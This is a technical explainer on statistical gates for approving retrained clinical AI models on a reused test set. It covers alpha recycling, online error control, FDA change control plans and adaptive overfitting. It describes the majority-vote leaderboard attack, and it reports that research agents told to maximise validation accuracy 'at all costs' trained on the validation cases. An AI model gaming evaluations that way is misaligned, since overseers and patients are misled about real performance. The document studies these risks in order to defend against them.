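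The supplier has fewer graphs to choose from, because Holm's test and the improved fallback test both send alpha back to earlier updates. Rerunning Holm's test each time a new p-value arrives doesn't solve this because, as Robertson and colleagues point out, repeating such a test on a growing list can change past decisions. Suppose alpha is 0.05 and p-values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20 arrive in that order. After the first test, Holm's threshold is 0.05 and update 1 passes. After the second, the thresholds are 0.025 and 0.05 and both updates pass. After the third, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0167, so nothing passes, and the hospital would have to withdraw two updates that it already uses. Leaving them in use would defeat the correction, because update 1 would have used all of alpha and the later updates would have used more.

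### One plan under three tests

The table shows three forward-only tests applied to the release plan, with an alpha of 0.05. The Bonferroni correction splits alpha equally among the updates. The fixed-sequence test assigns all of it to update 1. The fallback test starts with 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01 for updates 1, 2 and 3, and each approved update's full alpha, including any it received, goes to the next update.

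| Test | Thresholds if p = 0.02, 0.03, 0.20 | Approved | Thresholds if p = 0.20, 0.004, 0.015 | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.0167, 0.0167, 0.0167 | none | 0.0167, 0.0167, 0.0167 | 2 and 3 |
| Fixed sequence | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 0.05, then stop | none |
| Fallback | 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 0.03, 0.01, 0.02 | 2 and 3 |

With the first set of p-values, the early updates have moderately good results. The fallback test approves update 1 at 0.03, and recycling that alpha raises the threshold for update 2 from 0.01 to 0.04. With the second set, the first update fails and the next two do well. The fixed-sequence test stops immediately, but the fallback test continues because updates 2 and 3 have some alpha of their own. Without recycling, the initial thresholds of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01 would have produced only one approval in each case.

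The fallback test can approve fewer updates than the fixed-sequence test or the equal Bonferroni split. If all three p-values were 0.04, the fixed-sequence test would approve every update and the fallback test none. If they were 0.20, 0.015 and 0.015, the equal Bonferroni split would approve the last two and the fallback test none, because update 2 would miss its threshold of 0.01 and pass no alpha to update 3. The order of a release plan depends on when the data and the engineers are available, so a supplier cannot always put the most promising update first. This is a reason to reserve some alpha for later updates.

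Alpha can flow backwards if the hospital is willing to approve a refused update later. Suppose we add an edge of weight 1 from update 3 back to update 1, and the p-values are 0.04, 0.004 and 0.015. The fallback test refuses update 1 at 0.03, then approves update 2 at 0.01 and update 3 at 0.02. The 0.02 returns to update 1, raising its threshold to 0.05, so its p-value of 0.04 passes. The gate must reuse that p-value rather than rerun the test. Late approval is of little use for successive versions of one model, since a better version is already running. It makes more sense when the updates concern separate things, such as alarms for three different wards.

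### When nobody knows how many updates there will be

A release plan can also give a rule instead of a list of updates, such as retraining every three months on all admissions so far for as long as the product is on sale. The test results still don't influence the updates, but alpha can't be divided by the number of updates because that number has no fixed total. Statisticians call this online multiple testing. In *An Exhaustive ADDIS Principle for Online FWER Control* (2024), Fischer, Bofill Roig and Brannath name model updates as one of its applications and argue that controlling the family-wise error rate makes the benchmark model likely to improve steadily.

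The simplest online method is alpha-spending, which Foster and Stine introduced in 2008. The supplier chooses an infinite series of fractions $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\dots$ that add up to 1 and tests update $i$ at the threshold $\alpha\gamma_i$. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (Yao, Robertson and Jaki, 2026) gives an example in which $\gamma_i$ is proportional to $i^{-1.6}$. With an alpha of 10%, the first threshold is then 4.4%, the second 1.4% and the tenth 0.11%. An update with a true AUC gain of 0.03 and a standard error of 0.02 has a 42% chance of approval if it comes first and a 6% chance if it comes tenth.

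Tian and Ramdas (2021) extended older Bonferroni-based closed tests, including the fallback test, to this setting. In online fallback, an approved update passes its alpha to the next one:

$$\alpha_i=\alpha\gamma_i+\alpha_{i-1}R_{i-1}.$$

If the gate approves the first five updates in the series above, the sixth has a threshold of 7.6%, compared with 0.25% under alpha-spending. But if the gate refuses the sixth, the threshold for the seventh falls back to 0.19%. A graph with more edges can make this drop smaller by passing part of each approved update's alpha directly to updates after the next one.

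Alpha-spending and online fallback both keep the chance of any false approval at or below alpha on a reused test set, however the p-values depend on one another. For alpha-spending, this follows from the union bound. For online fallback, the first $m$ updates form a forward-only graph with fixed weights, so the earlier proof gives the bound for those updates. The bound holds for every $m$, so it holds for the whole series.

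The weights do have to be fixed at the start. Fischer and colleagues summarise most of these procedures by a condition on the thresholds,

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,(1-R_i)\le\alpha,$$

which says that the alpha held by refused updates never exceeds the total. A supplier might take this as permission to redistribute the rest by hand after each decision. But the four-update gate of Goeman and Solari also satisfies the condition, and its error rate can exceed alpha.

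Online fallback recycles alpha only after an approval, and approvals become rare as the thresholds shrink. According to Fischer and colleagues, Tian and Ramdas found in simulations that this family of methods has low power. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to recycle alpha after some refusals too.

### Recycling after a refusal

Tian and Ramdas proposed such a method, called ADDIS (short for adaptive discarding). It uses two cut-offs for the p-value, a low $\lambda$ and a high $\tau$. A p-value at or below $\lambda$ suggests that the update is probably good, even if the gate refuses it. A p-value above $\tau$ is such weak evidence that the gate can treat the update as never tested. In both cases the update's alpha passes to later updates, and it is used up only when the p-value falls between the cut-offs.

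Fischer, Bofill Roig and Brannath (2024), in *ADDIS-Graphs for online error control with application to platform trials*, turned this idea into a graph. Let $U_j$ be 1 if the p-value of update $j$ lies outside the middle zone and 0 if it lies inside. With the same cut-offs for every update, the threshold is

$$\alpha_i=(\tau-\lambda)\,\alpha\gamma_i+\sum_{j<i} g_{ji}\,\alpha_j\,U_j.$$

Unlike the forward-only graph, this procedure passes alpha on when $U_j=1$ instead of only after an approval. In exchange, it multiplies every initial threshold by $\tau-\lambda$. With an alpha of 10%, $\tau=0.8$, $\lambda=0.08$ and the same series of fractions, and with all alpha passing to the next update, the first threshold is 3.15% instead of 4.4%. If the first p-value is 0.05, the gate blocks the update, but its alpha still passes on and the second threshold is 4.2%. Under online fallback, the second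 threshold would have been 1.4%.

The reason this can control errors is that a useless update often lands in the middle zone. If its p-value is uniform, meaning equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and is independent of earlier results, then

$$P(p_i\le\alpha_i)=\mathbb{E}[\alpha_i]=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\alpha_i\,\mathbf 1\{\lambda<p_i\le\tau\}}{\tau-\lambda}\right],$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\dots\}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The weights of the graph guarantee that the fractions on the right, summed over all updates, never exceed alpha. The union bound then limits the family-wise error rate to alpha.

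The second equality fails on a reused test set. It requires the chance of landing in the middle zone not to depend on the earlier p-values, which determined $\alpha_i$. Suppose two useless updates change the model in opposite directions, so that one looks good on exactly the samples where the other looks bad and $p_2=1-p_1$. With the same alpha and cut-offs, $\gamma_1=0.9$, $\gamma_2=0.1$, and all alpha passing from the first update to the second, the gate falsely approves the first update if $p_1\le 0.0648$. If $p_1$ is above 0.8, the gate discards the first result and tests the second update at 0.072, falsely approving it if $p_1\ge 0.928$. The two false approvals never occur together, so their probabilities add and the family-wise error rate is 13.7% instead of 10%. Online fallback with the same fractions stays at exactly 10%.

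How much of a problem this is depends on where the data come from. Robertson and colleagues rank applications of online testing by difficulty. Website experiments on separate visitors give independent tests. Treatments in a platform trial share a control group, so their results are positively dependent. Tests run by researchers querying one public database can have any pattern of dependence. A reused test set resembles the public database because every p-value comes from the same patients.

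ADDIS-Graphs can handle limited dependence if the statistician lists, for each hypothesis, the earlier ones that conflict with it, meaning that their p-values are not independent of its own. The graph then has no edges between conflicting hypotheses, and the remaining edges can carry more alpha to compensate. In a platform trial, for example, alpha can pass from one treatment to another that joined after the first had left, provided each is compared only with control patients recruited while it was in the trial. Similarly, a supplier who replaced the test set with new patients every January could pass alpha from one year's updates to the next year's.

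If all updates share one test set permanently, every pair of updates conflicts and the graph has no edges left. The threshold for update $i$ is then $(\tau-\lambda)\alpha\gamma_i$, which at best equals the plain alpha-spending threshold, when $\tau=1$ and $\lambda=0$. Online fallback is therefore the better choice for a permanent test set, because it can still recycle alpha after approvals.

Newer versions of ADDIS have not removed this limit. The exhaustive version by Fischer and colleagues uses less alpha for each result in the middle zone, and under independence no valid procedure can enlarge the set of outcomes in which this version rejects at least one hypothesis. But its proof relies even more heavily on independence. In November 2026, Yao and colleagues extended ADDIS to trials that test each treatment several times. They acknowledge that sharing a control group between treatments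 may violate the independence assumption, in which case error control has no theoretical guarantee and statisticians would have to assess the effect case by case.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The predetermined change control plan for medical devices is the closest real counterpart to a written release plan. US law normally requires a manufacturer to make a new submission to the FDA when it significantly changes a device. That rule suits a hip implant better than a model that its maker retrains every few months. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) traces the plan to a 2019 FDA proposal and its legal basis to a 2022 act. Such plans could apply to many products, as the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices.

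The FDA issued its final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 (on the 18th, according to Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025). The guidance is not binding, and FDA staff described the plans as fully optional in a January 2025 webinar (FDA, *Final Guidance*, 2025). But owners must follow a plan once it is authorised. Under the December 2024 text, a device that departs from its plan would generally count as adulterated and misbranded, and the law prohibits selling such devices across state lines.

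A plan has three parts, which the FDA also lists in its summary of the 2025 reissue:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. It says how often the manufacturer expects to release updates, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every site will get the same version.
- The modification protocol sets out, for each change, how the manufacturer will collect and separate data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. It includes the acceptance criteria and the statistical tests.
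- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, its effect on the other changes and the cumulative effect of all of them.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples resembles the blood-pressure model. An intensive care monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The new version must show a significant reduction, and its sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's. A retrained version that passes can go on sale without a new submission. If the maker then discovers that the model can also predict instability before it begins, advertising this requires a new submission, because the plan contained neither the claim nor a method for testing it.

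A plan like this specifies the changes, the criteria and the tests before the results exist, which is much of what the graphical procedure needs. The FDA also wants the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. An update that must pass both comparisons does not need its threshold split between them, because a false approval would still require rejecting at least one true null hypothesis. But the null hypothesis for the second comparison depends on earlier approvals, which makes this requirement less convenient for the procedure.

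### What the guidance says about reused test data

The FDA asks manufacturers to sequester their test data, meaning that they "do not have access to the test data set" for developing the device. It says this is "to prevent overfitting and misquotes of test performance". It also expects manufacturers to collect new data for their modifications and asks how they will complement or replace older data so that results reflect current patients.

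The guidance does not forbid reusing test data. An appendix lists questions for manufacturers, including one for those who plan to use test data several times: "what measures are in place to prevent unwanted bias" that could arise from their "learning substantial information about the test data set and results". The guidance does not name a suitable measure or limit the number of tests.

Sequestering the test set helps prevent information from leaking into development, which keeps each p-value valid, but it doesn't correct for the number of tests. A manufacturer that retrains a model every three months for five years and tests each of the 20 versions at the 5% level has up to 20 chances of a false approval, even if it learns nothing from the test set.

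The guidance's recommendations on performance evaluation and statistical analysis include no correction across updates. They include acceptance criteria and "statistical tests for each planned modification". They also include testing the whole device after each change and "in aggregate for the planned modifications", but this checks how the changes work together, and a manufacturer can do it without limiting the family-wise error rate. In its advice to drug makers, by contrast, the FDA expects strong control of that rate when one trial supports several claims.

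The rule on failures leaves another gap. A manufacturer must record a failed evaluation and abandon the modification, unless an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan itself. In that case "performance testing may be conducted again". Retesting is reasonable if a corrupted file spoiled the first run. But a second test on the same patients gives a second chance of false approval, so it needs its own share of alpha unless the fault would have invalidated a passing result too.

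A page on FDA researchers' work, *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*, warns that testing a series of updates on one dataset can give misleading, overly optimistic results. The page, which dates from when the guidance was still a draft, states, "There is a need for methods to re-use evaluation datasets safely", and lists the 2022 paper by Feng and colleagues among its resources.

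A manufacturer could add a graphical procedure to a change control plan without waiting for the FDA to ask. The modification protocol already has a place for the statistical analysis, where alpha, the node weights and the edge weights would take up a few lines. For three named changes, the protocol could specify the fallback weights of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. For retraining every three months with no end date, it could specify a series of fractions and the online fallback rule. Once the FDA had authorised the plan, the manufacturer could not change the weights after a disappointing result without departing from the protocol.

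## What happens when the developer has seen earlier results

A release plan keeps test results out of development, but few developers would want to work that way for long. If the gate refuses a version of the blood-pressure model that gives more weight to age, the supplier will try something else, and its next attempt will depend on the refusal. The earlier proof of error control then no longer applies, because "fixed in advance" covers three separate premises:

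- The list of hypotheses is complete before anyone sees the data.
- The node weights and edge weights do not depend on the results.
- Each p-value is valid, so an unacceptable update gets a p-value of $x$ or less with probability at most $x$.

The supplier can keep the weights fixed by attaching them to positions in the series, such as "the fourth update", instead of to named updates. The list of updates is harder to keep fixed. The proof adds up error probabilities over $T$, the set of unacceptable updates, and assumes $T$ is fixed before the first test. If the supplier designs its second update after seeing the first result, a different sample of 500 patients might have led to a different second update, so $T$ depends on the sample. The third premise fails for the same reason, even with very little feedback.

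### How a p-value stops being valid

Suppose the supplier slightly raises the predicted risk for older patients, and that neither this change nor an equal reduction would affect the model's performance in the population. On the 500 test patients, one of the two changes will look better by chance. If the p-value for raising the predicted risk is $p$, the p-value for lowering it is about $1-p$.

The gate tests the first change at a threshold of 10%. If the change is approved, the supplier next submits a slightly larger change in the same direction. If it is refused, the supplier submits the opposite change. The second update therefore passes if the first change's p-value is $p\le 0.1$ or $p\ge 0.9$, which happens 20% of the time. That is twice as often as the threshold allows, even though the supplier learned only whether the first change was approved.

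Either of the two possible second updates has a valid p-value if the supplier commits to it before seeing the first result. The p-value becomes invalid when the supplier uses that result to choose between the updates and then tests the chosen one on the same patients.

Testing each update on new patients would solve the problem, because learning from earlier results can weaken the guarantee only if the gate also reuses the data. An unacceptable update would pass on a fresh sample with a probability no higher than its threshold, whatever the supplier had learned from the first 500 patients. Fixed thresholds that add up to alpha would then control the family-wise error rate, even if every update responded to all the earlier results.

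### Three sources of false approval

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, distinguish three ways a series of tests can produce false approvals. They study AI agents that rewrite their own code or prompts and keep the changes that score well, but the distinction applies to any gate.

One source of false approvals is picking the best of several candidates. If a developer builds eight useless versions and submits the one that scores highest on the test set, it passes 57% of the time, assuming independent results and a threshold of 10%. Another source is repeated testing, which gave fifteen independent useless updates a 79% chance of at least one false approval. Both problems would occur even if every round used new patients, and a gate can correct for both by dividing alpha by the number of comparisons.

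The remaining source is that later updates depend on the test set, as in the example of the two opposite changes. This happens only when the gate reuses data, and dividing alpha by the number of tests may not be enough to correct for it.

### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how far this dependence can go when a developer sees full scores. They had machine-learning competitions in mind, where contestants submit predictions for a hidden set of labels and a public leaderboard reports the accuracy. Their attack needs no knowledge of the subject:

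1. Generate $k$ lists of random yes-or-no predictions for the $n$ test cases.
2. Submit each list and note its accuracy.
3. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
4. Submit a new list that gives, for each case, the majority vote of the lists kept.

With 500 test cases and 100 random lists, about 50 lists survive the third step, with an average accuracy of 51.8%. None of them is likely to look remarkable. But because each is right slightly more often than wrong on these cases, the majority answer of the 50 lists is right about 60% of the time. On any other cases, both the individual lists and their majority answer are still no better than chance.

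Suppose a gate tests all 101 submissions against random guessing at an alpha of 10%. A Bonferroni correction gives each submission a p-value threshold of about 0.1%, which requires an accuracy of about 57%. The majority vote usually passes. The correction covers all 101 tests, and the developer did not pick the final list as the best of several candidates, so the false approval comes from the final list's dependence on the test set.

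For models fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's bound, combined with the union bound, limits how misleading the scores can be. The probability that any of $k$ scores differs from the true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

With 101 models and 500 cases, the bound gives a probability of less than 1% for an error above ten percentage points, but the majority vote has an error of about ten points on average. Blum and Hardt explain that the bound does not cover the majority vote, because the developer may have built each model from the earlier models and their scores, which depend on the test cases. They apply the same warning to a t-test in their own leaderboard rule, which they call "primarily heuristic".

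The error also grows much faster with the number of submissions. This table gives the approximate expected accuracies of the best single random list and the majority vote on 500 reused cases.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | Majority vote on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.6% | 60% | 50% |
| 500 | 56.8% | 71% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 57.7% | 87% | 50% |

The largest error grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ for a fixed list of models, whereas under the attack it grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$ until the vote is right on nearly every test case.

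In Blum and Hardt's experiment, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels. The final submission scored well above 50% on those 4,000 and close to 50% on the other 8,000. Moderate rounding does not prevent the attack, because their theorem still holds if each reported score is off by up to $1/\sqrt n$, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 cases.

No hospital supplier would submit random predictions, but Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) note in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that the strategy resembles the common practice of combining selected models into one, which a developer might do without intending to cheat. The attack requires the developer to see the scores. A gate that reported only its decisions would probably have refused all 100 random lists, so the developer could not have told which to keep.

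### A developer who sees only decisions

Feng and colleagues gave their simulated developer decision-only feedback, so it learned only whether each update passed. In the 50-update simulation described earlier, the outcome depended on six of 100 input variables, each with a coefficient of 0.75 in a logistic regression (a formula that converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability). The original model already had all the correct coefficients.

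The developer changed the coefficient of each irrelevant variable by 0.6, first one way and then the other, and kept going in any direction that the gate approved. The researchers repeated the process 400 times. The required AUC gain rose by 0.01 after each approval.

The uncorrected gate made at least one false approval in 75% of runs, and the reported AUC rose while the true AUC fell. Four corrected gates, one with a Bonferroni correction and three with graphical procedures, all kept the family-wise error rate to the intended 10%.

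The 75% does not measure the effect of learning from earlier decisions. All four corrected gates allowed for every update that the developer might have proposed after any sequence of decisions. No gate corrected for the 50 tests alone, so the simulation does not compare the two corrections.

Correcting for 50 tests would have been enough to control the error rate. The original model was optimal, so the first approval in any run had to be false. Until that approval, the developer had seen only refusals, so it was following a sequence of at most 50 updates that could have been fixed in advance. With a threshold of 0.2% for each update, the union bound limits the chance of any approval in that sequence to 10%. The 75% therefore came from repeated testing. Learning from decisions mattered only after the first error, when the developer built further updates on the wrongly approved one, and this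 probably widened the gap between the reported and the true AUC.

If the developer sees the gate's earlier decisions, the chance of a false approval can exceed alpha despite a correction for the number of tests, when some of the approvals are correct. Suppose a gate tests three updates at 3.33% each, for a total alpha of 10%. The first two are good, but each passes only about half the time. There are four possible pairs of decisions, and the developer has a different unacceptable third update ready for each pair. In the worst case, each of these four updates would get a p-value below 3.33% only in samples that lead the developer to submit it. No sample would then give more than one of them a p-value that low, so the chance of a false approval is four times 3.33%, or 13.3%. The gate needs to correct for all four possible third updates, although it will test only one of them.

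### How trials change their plans

Trial statisticians also change their plans after seeing results. They may drop a dose, recruit more patients or concentrate on a subgroup, but they must still control the family-wise error rate. *Adaptive graph-based multiple testing procedures* (Klinglmueller, Posch and Koenig, 2014) uses conditional error rates to extend the graphical procedure to such trials.

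Suppose a trial will test a single null hypothesis, that a drug does not work, on 500 patients at a threshold of 10%, and the statistician looks at the results after 250. The conditional error rate is the probability that the planned final test will reject the null hypothesis, given the results so far and assuming that the drug does not work. This rate is about 21% if the estimated effect at the halfway point is one standard error above zero, and about 0.25% if it is one standard error below. For a drug that does not work, the rate averages exactly 10% over all possible halfway results.

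The statistician may therefore replace the rest of the trial with any other test whose false positive rate, given the first half, is no higher than the conditional error rate. After the promising first half, the new test could be one on the remaining patients at a threshold of 21%. The statistician does not have to list the possible changes in advance.

For a graph, the calculation has to cover every joint hypothesis $H_J$. The statistician adds up the conditional error rates of its members,

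$$B_J=\sum_{j\in J}P_{H_J}\big(p_j\le w_j(J)\,\alpha \,\big|\, \text{data so far}\big),$$

and tests $H_J$ on the remaining patients at level $B_J$. If $H_J$ is true, the average of $B_J$ over all possible early results is at most alpha, because the weights add up to no more than 1. If $B_J$ reaches 1, the statistician can reject $H_J$ immediately. Closed testing then combines the results as before.

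*Visualizing multiple objectives in flexible and group sequential trials* (Klinglmueller, 2015) works through a trial of two treatments for multiple sclerosis with an alpha of 2.5%. At the second of three analyses, the first treatment succeeds on its primary endpoint (relapses), and its alpha moves to its secondary endpoint (brain lesions). The sponsor then stops recruiting patients for that treatment. The alpha would stay on the lesion endpoint, even though no more data will arrive for it.

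The statistician can use the conditional error rates to move this alpha to the second treatment. In the joint hypothesis covering its relapse endpoint and the stuck lesion endpoint, the rates are 3.3% and 5.7%, and the relapse endpoint can use the total of 9%. Once the statistician has checked the other joint hypotheses too, the second treatment succeeds if its p-value on the final group of patients alone is below about 8.7%. This is equivalent to raising its threshold on the whole trial's data from 1.18% to 2.31%. In the example, its p-value on the whole trial's data is 2.1%, so the treatment succeeds only because the alpha could be moved.

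All of this depends on patients whose results nobody has used yet. The gate has none left after its first test because it runs every update on all 500 patients. Given the complete data, a planned test either rejects or does not, so its conditional error rate is 1 or 0, which leaves no chance of error to reassign. The supplier could save patients for later by dividing the test set among its updates, but with 15 updates, each would get about 33 patients, and the standard error of its AUC gain would rise from 0.02 to nearly 0.08.

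### How much harm reuse does in practice

Machine-learning researchers have reused test sets for years without these precautions, with better results than the theory would suggest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used to compare classifiers for almost ten years. They repeated the original selection process as closely as they could to build sets of 2,000 and 10,000 images, respectively, then ran a wide range of existing models on them.

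Every model did worse on the new images, losing 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models kept almost the same order, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. If developers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the later models should have lost the most, because they had the most opportunity to adapt. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse of the old test set was an unlikely cause of the drop.

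Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison. It typically splits each test set at random into a public part, used for the scores reported during the competition, and a private part, used only for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, 40 of which used AUC. It found little sign of overfitting, even in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions. The best submissions sometimes scored higher on the public part than on the private part, typically by less than one percentage point of accuracy.

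The exceptions are more worrying for a hospital. One competition with a large gap between public and private scores had a public test set of 90 cases, and another had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treated these as outliers, partly because scores on small samples vary so much by chance. They suggested using at least 10,000 test cases to protect against overfitting, while the blood-pressure gate has 500. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also includes competitions with large gaps, but some were chosen for that reason, so they do not show how common such gaps are.

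A 2019 paper by Mania and colleagues suggests that ordinary reuse might be fairly safe because models tend to make the same mistakes. Across 66 ImageNet models, a pair was both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. A developer who tries many similar models therefore has fewer separate chances to get a good score by luck.

The size of the ImageNet test set helps even more. With 50,000 images and a typical accuracy of 75.6%, Mania and colleagues calculate that a researcher could test 257,397 models fixed in advance and be 95% sure that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for the similarity between models roughly quadruples that number. With 500 cases, the margin of error for a single model of the same accuracy is 3.8 points.

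In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Zrnic and Hardt (2019) look instead at how people use the results they have seen. The majority-vote attack weights every past score equally. A developer who gradually forgets old results, or relies mainly on early ones, cannot combine them as effectively. If the developer forgets at a constant rate and a suitable algorithm answers the queries, the possible error grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, as it does for a fixed list. This is a mathematical result that assumes such forgetting, and a supplier that keeps a complete log of its experiments may not fit the assumption.

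Automated developers keep complete logs and can run hundreds of experiments. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested research agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. The agents repeatedly trained a model, saw its score on a validation set, which served as the reused test set, and decided what to try next. For up to several hundred rounds, performance on hidden data kept pace with the validation scores on all eight tasks.

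The researchers attribute this to the agents finding strategies too simple to contain much information about individual validation examples. To check this, they summarised each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens (word fragments) and gave the summary to a new agent that had the training data but not the validation set. The new agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

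The same agents overfitted when the researchers told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs" and let them see the validation cases. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data, often because an agent had trained its model on the validation cases. Sequestering the test set, as the FDA asks manufacturers to do, would prevent this particular form of overfitting.

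The reassuring half of the experiment used validation sets of at least 5,000 cases, so it doesn't show what would happen if such an agent used a small test set. Some test sets are small and heavily used. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on a single private set of 100 tasks by 2024 and acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

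A gate also needs more precision than a leaderboard. An error of one percentage point rarely matters to researchers who want to know whether a field is making progress. In the blood-pressure study, the required AUC gain rose by only 0.01 after each approval, so an error of the same size could get a useless update approved.

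## Counting every possible history of approvals

The gate that tested three updates at 3.33% each could reach an error rate of 13.3% because the developer had four third updates ready, one for each pair of earlier decisions. Counting the first update and the two possible second ones, the developer might have submitted any of seven updates, but the gate corrected for only three. Feng and colleagues correct for all seven by testing each at 10%/7, or 1.43%. The four possible third updates then contribute at most 5.7% together, and the error rate stays within 10% whatever the developer does.

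### From approval histories to a fixed list

The earlier supplier first raises the predicted risk for older patients, then raises it further after an approval or lowers it after a refusal. It could write down all three updates before the first test. Data from the 500 test patients determine which two updates reach the gate, but don't affect what is on the list.

An approval history can be written as a string of ones and zeros, so that 10 means an approval followed by a refusal. Before test $t$ there are $2^{t-1}$ possible histories, and each leads to one update. A series of $T$ tests therefore has

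$$1+2+4+\dots+2^{T-1}=2^T-1$$

possible updates, which make up the history tree. Four tests give 15 possible updates and fifteen tests give 32,767. The gate sees a single path through the tree, with one update per test.

The approval history identifies the last approved model, so every update in the tree has a definite null hypothesis even if the gate compares each update with that model. In the blood-pressure study, the history also determines the required AUC gain, which depends on the number of approvals.

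The argument has three premises:

- The test set is independent of everything else that shapes the updates, including the original model and all the training data.
- The developer learns nothing about the test set except the gate's decisions.
- The developer fixes the number of tests, $T$, at the start.

Under the first two premises, the update that follows history $a$ depends only on $a$ and on things unrelated to the test patients. Its p-value, $p_a$, is therefore as valid as if the supplier had built the update before anyone recruited those patients. Sun and colleagues adopt the same two premises for self-improving agents and derive a similar guarantee.

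### Histories that did not happen

A valid p-value for an unacceptable update is 3% or less in at most 3% of all possible samples of patients. But among the samples that lead to one particular history of approvals, it can be that small much more often, as the example of the two opposite changes showed.

The proof therefore never conditions on the history. For an unacceptable update that would follow history $a$ and face the threshold $c_a$,

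$$P(\text{history } a \text{ occurs and } p_a\le c_a)\;\le\;P(p_a\le c_a)\;\le\;c_a.$$

The middle term covers every possible sample, including those in which the developer never builds the update, which is why Sun and colleagues call $a$ "a fixed hypothetical history". If each of the $2^T-1$ updates has the threshold $\alpha/(2^T-1)$, the union bound limits the family-wise error rate to $\alpha$.

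In that example, an alpha of 10% gives each of the three possible updates a threshold of 3.33%. The two opposite changes have p-values of $p$ and $1-p$, so the gate makes a false approval when $p$ is at most 3.33% or at least 96.67%, which happens 6.7% of the time.

### Fixed and random strategies

Equal thresholds waste alpha, so Feng and colleagues recycle it within the tree. Two lemmas let them use the graphical procedure there. One states that if the developer has a fixed strategy, the gate is equivalent to a graph specified in advance. A fixed strategy is a rule that gives the next update and the weights for testing it after every possible history. The proof for a fixed list applies because this rule exists before the first test, even if the developer works out only the parts it needs.

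Real developers are less predictable. They use random seeds, change their minds and hire new engineers. The other lemma treats such a developer as one who draws a fixed strategy at random and then follows it. If $S$ is the strategy drawn, then

$$P(\text{false approval})=\sum_s P(S=s)\,P(\text{false approval}\mid S=s)\;\le\;\alpha,$$

because each conditional probability on the right is at most alpha. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) contains the same step: once the analyst's random choices are fixed, each new query is a function of the earlier queries and answers.

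Nobody has to write the strategy down or even be able to describe it, but it must be drawn independently of the test set. A developer who had seen the test patients could choose a strategy that leads to a false approval on those patients. The conditional probability in the formula would then no longer be that strategy's ordinary error rate.

At least two systems counted histories before the 2022 paper, though neither recycles alpha. Blum and Hardt drew a tree of everything a competition entrant might submit and applied the union bound to all of it. Their leaderboard changes an entrant's score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set step. This can happen only a limited number of times, so the tree has relatively few branches. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, describe a system that automatically tests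 each new version of a model and reports to the developer whether it passed. They assume that the developer is deterministic or pseudo-random, and correct for $2^T$ histories in a series of $T$ tests.

### Updates that nobody builds

Closed testing seems to require testing far too many hypotheses here. The history tree for fifteen tests contains 32,767 individual hypotheses, and the number of joint hypotheses has 9,864 digits. Nearly all of them involve updates the developer will never build, so they will never have p-values.

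The shortcut that Bretz and colleagues use with weighted Bonferroni tests removes the difficulty, because the gate can approve an update by comparing $p_a$ with its current threshold, whatever the other p-values would have been. Feng and colleagues point out that without this shortcut, a gate with an adaptive developer could not calculate anything.

The gate must also approve or reject each update before the p-values of later updates are available. For a closed test to do this, its rejection of a joint hypothesis about the updates so far must still hold when later updates are added to that hypothesis. Fischer, Bofill Roig and Brannath (2022) call this property predictability in *The Online Closure Principle* and prove that every online procedure with strong control of the family-wise error rate can be written as a closed test that has it.

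A simple gate without the property tests the first update at 10% when it is alone in its group and at 5% when a second update joins it. If the first p-value is 7%, the gate rejects $H_1$ when tested alone. To approve the first update, it must also reject $H_1\cap H_2$, which it does only if the second p-value is at most 5%, so it has to wait for the second test to finish. In the history tree, alpha moves only from earlier updates to later ones, so adding a later update to a group leaves the weights of the earlier ones unchanged. The gate can therefore decide on each update as soon as its test is over.

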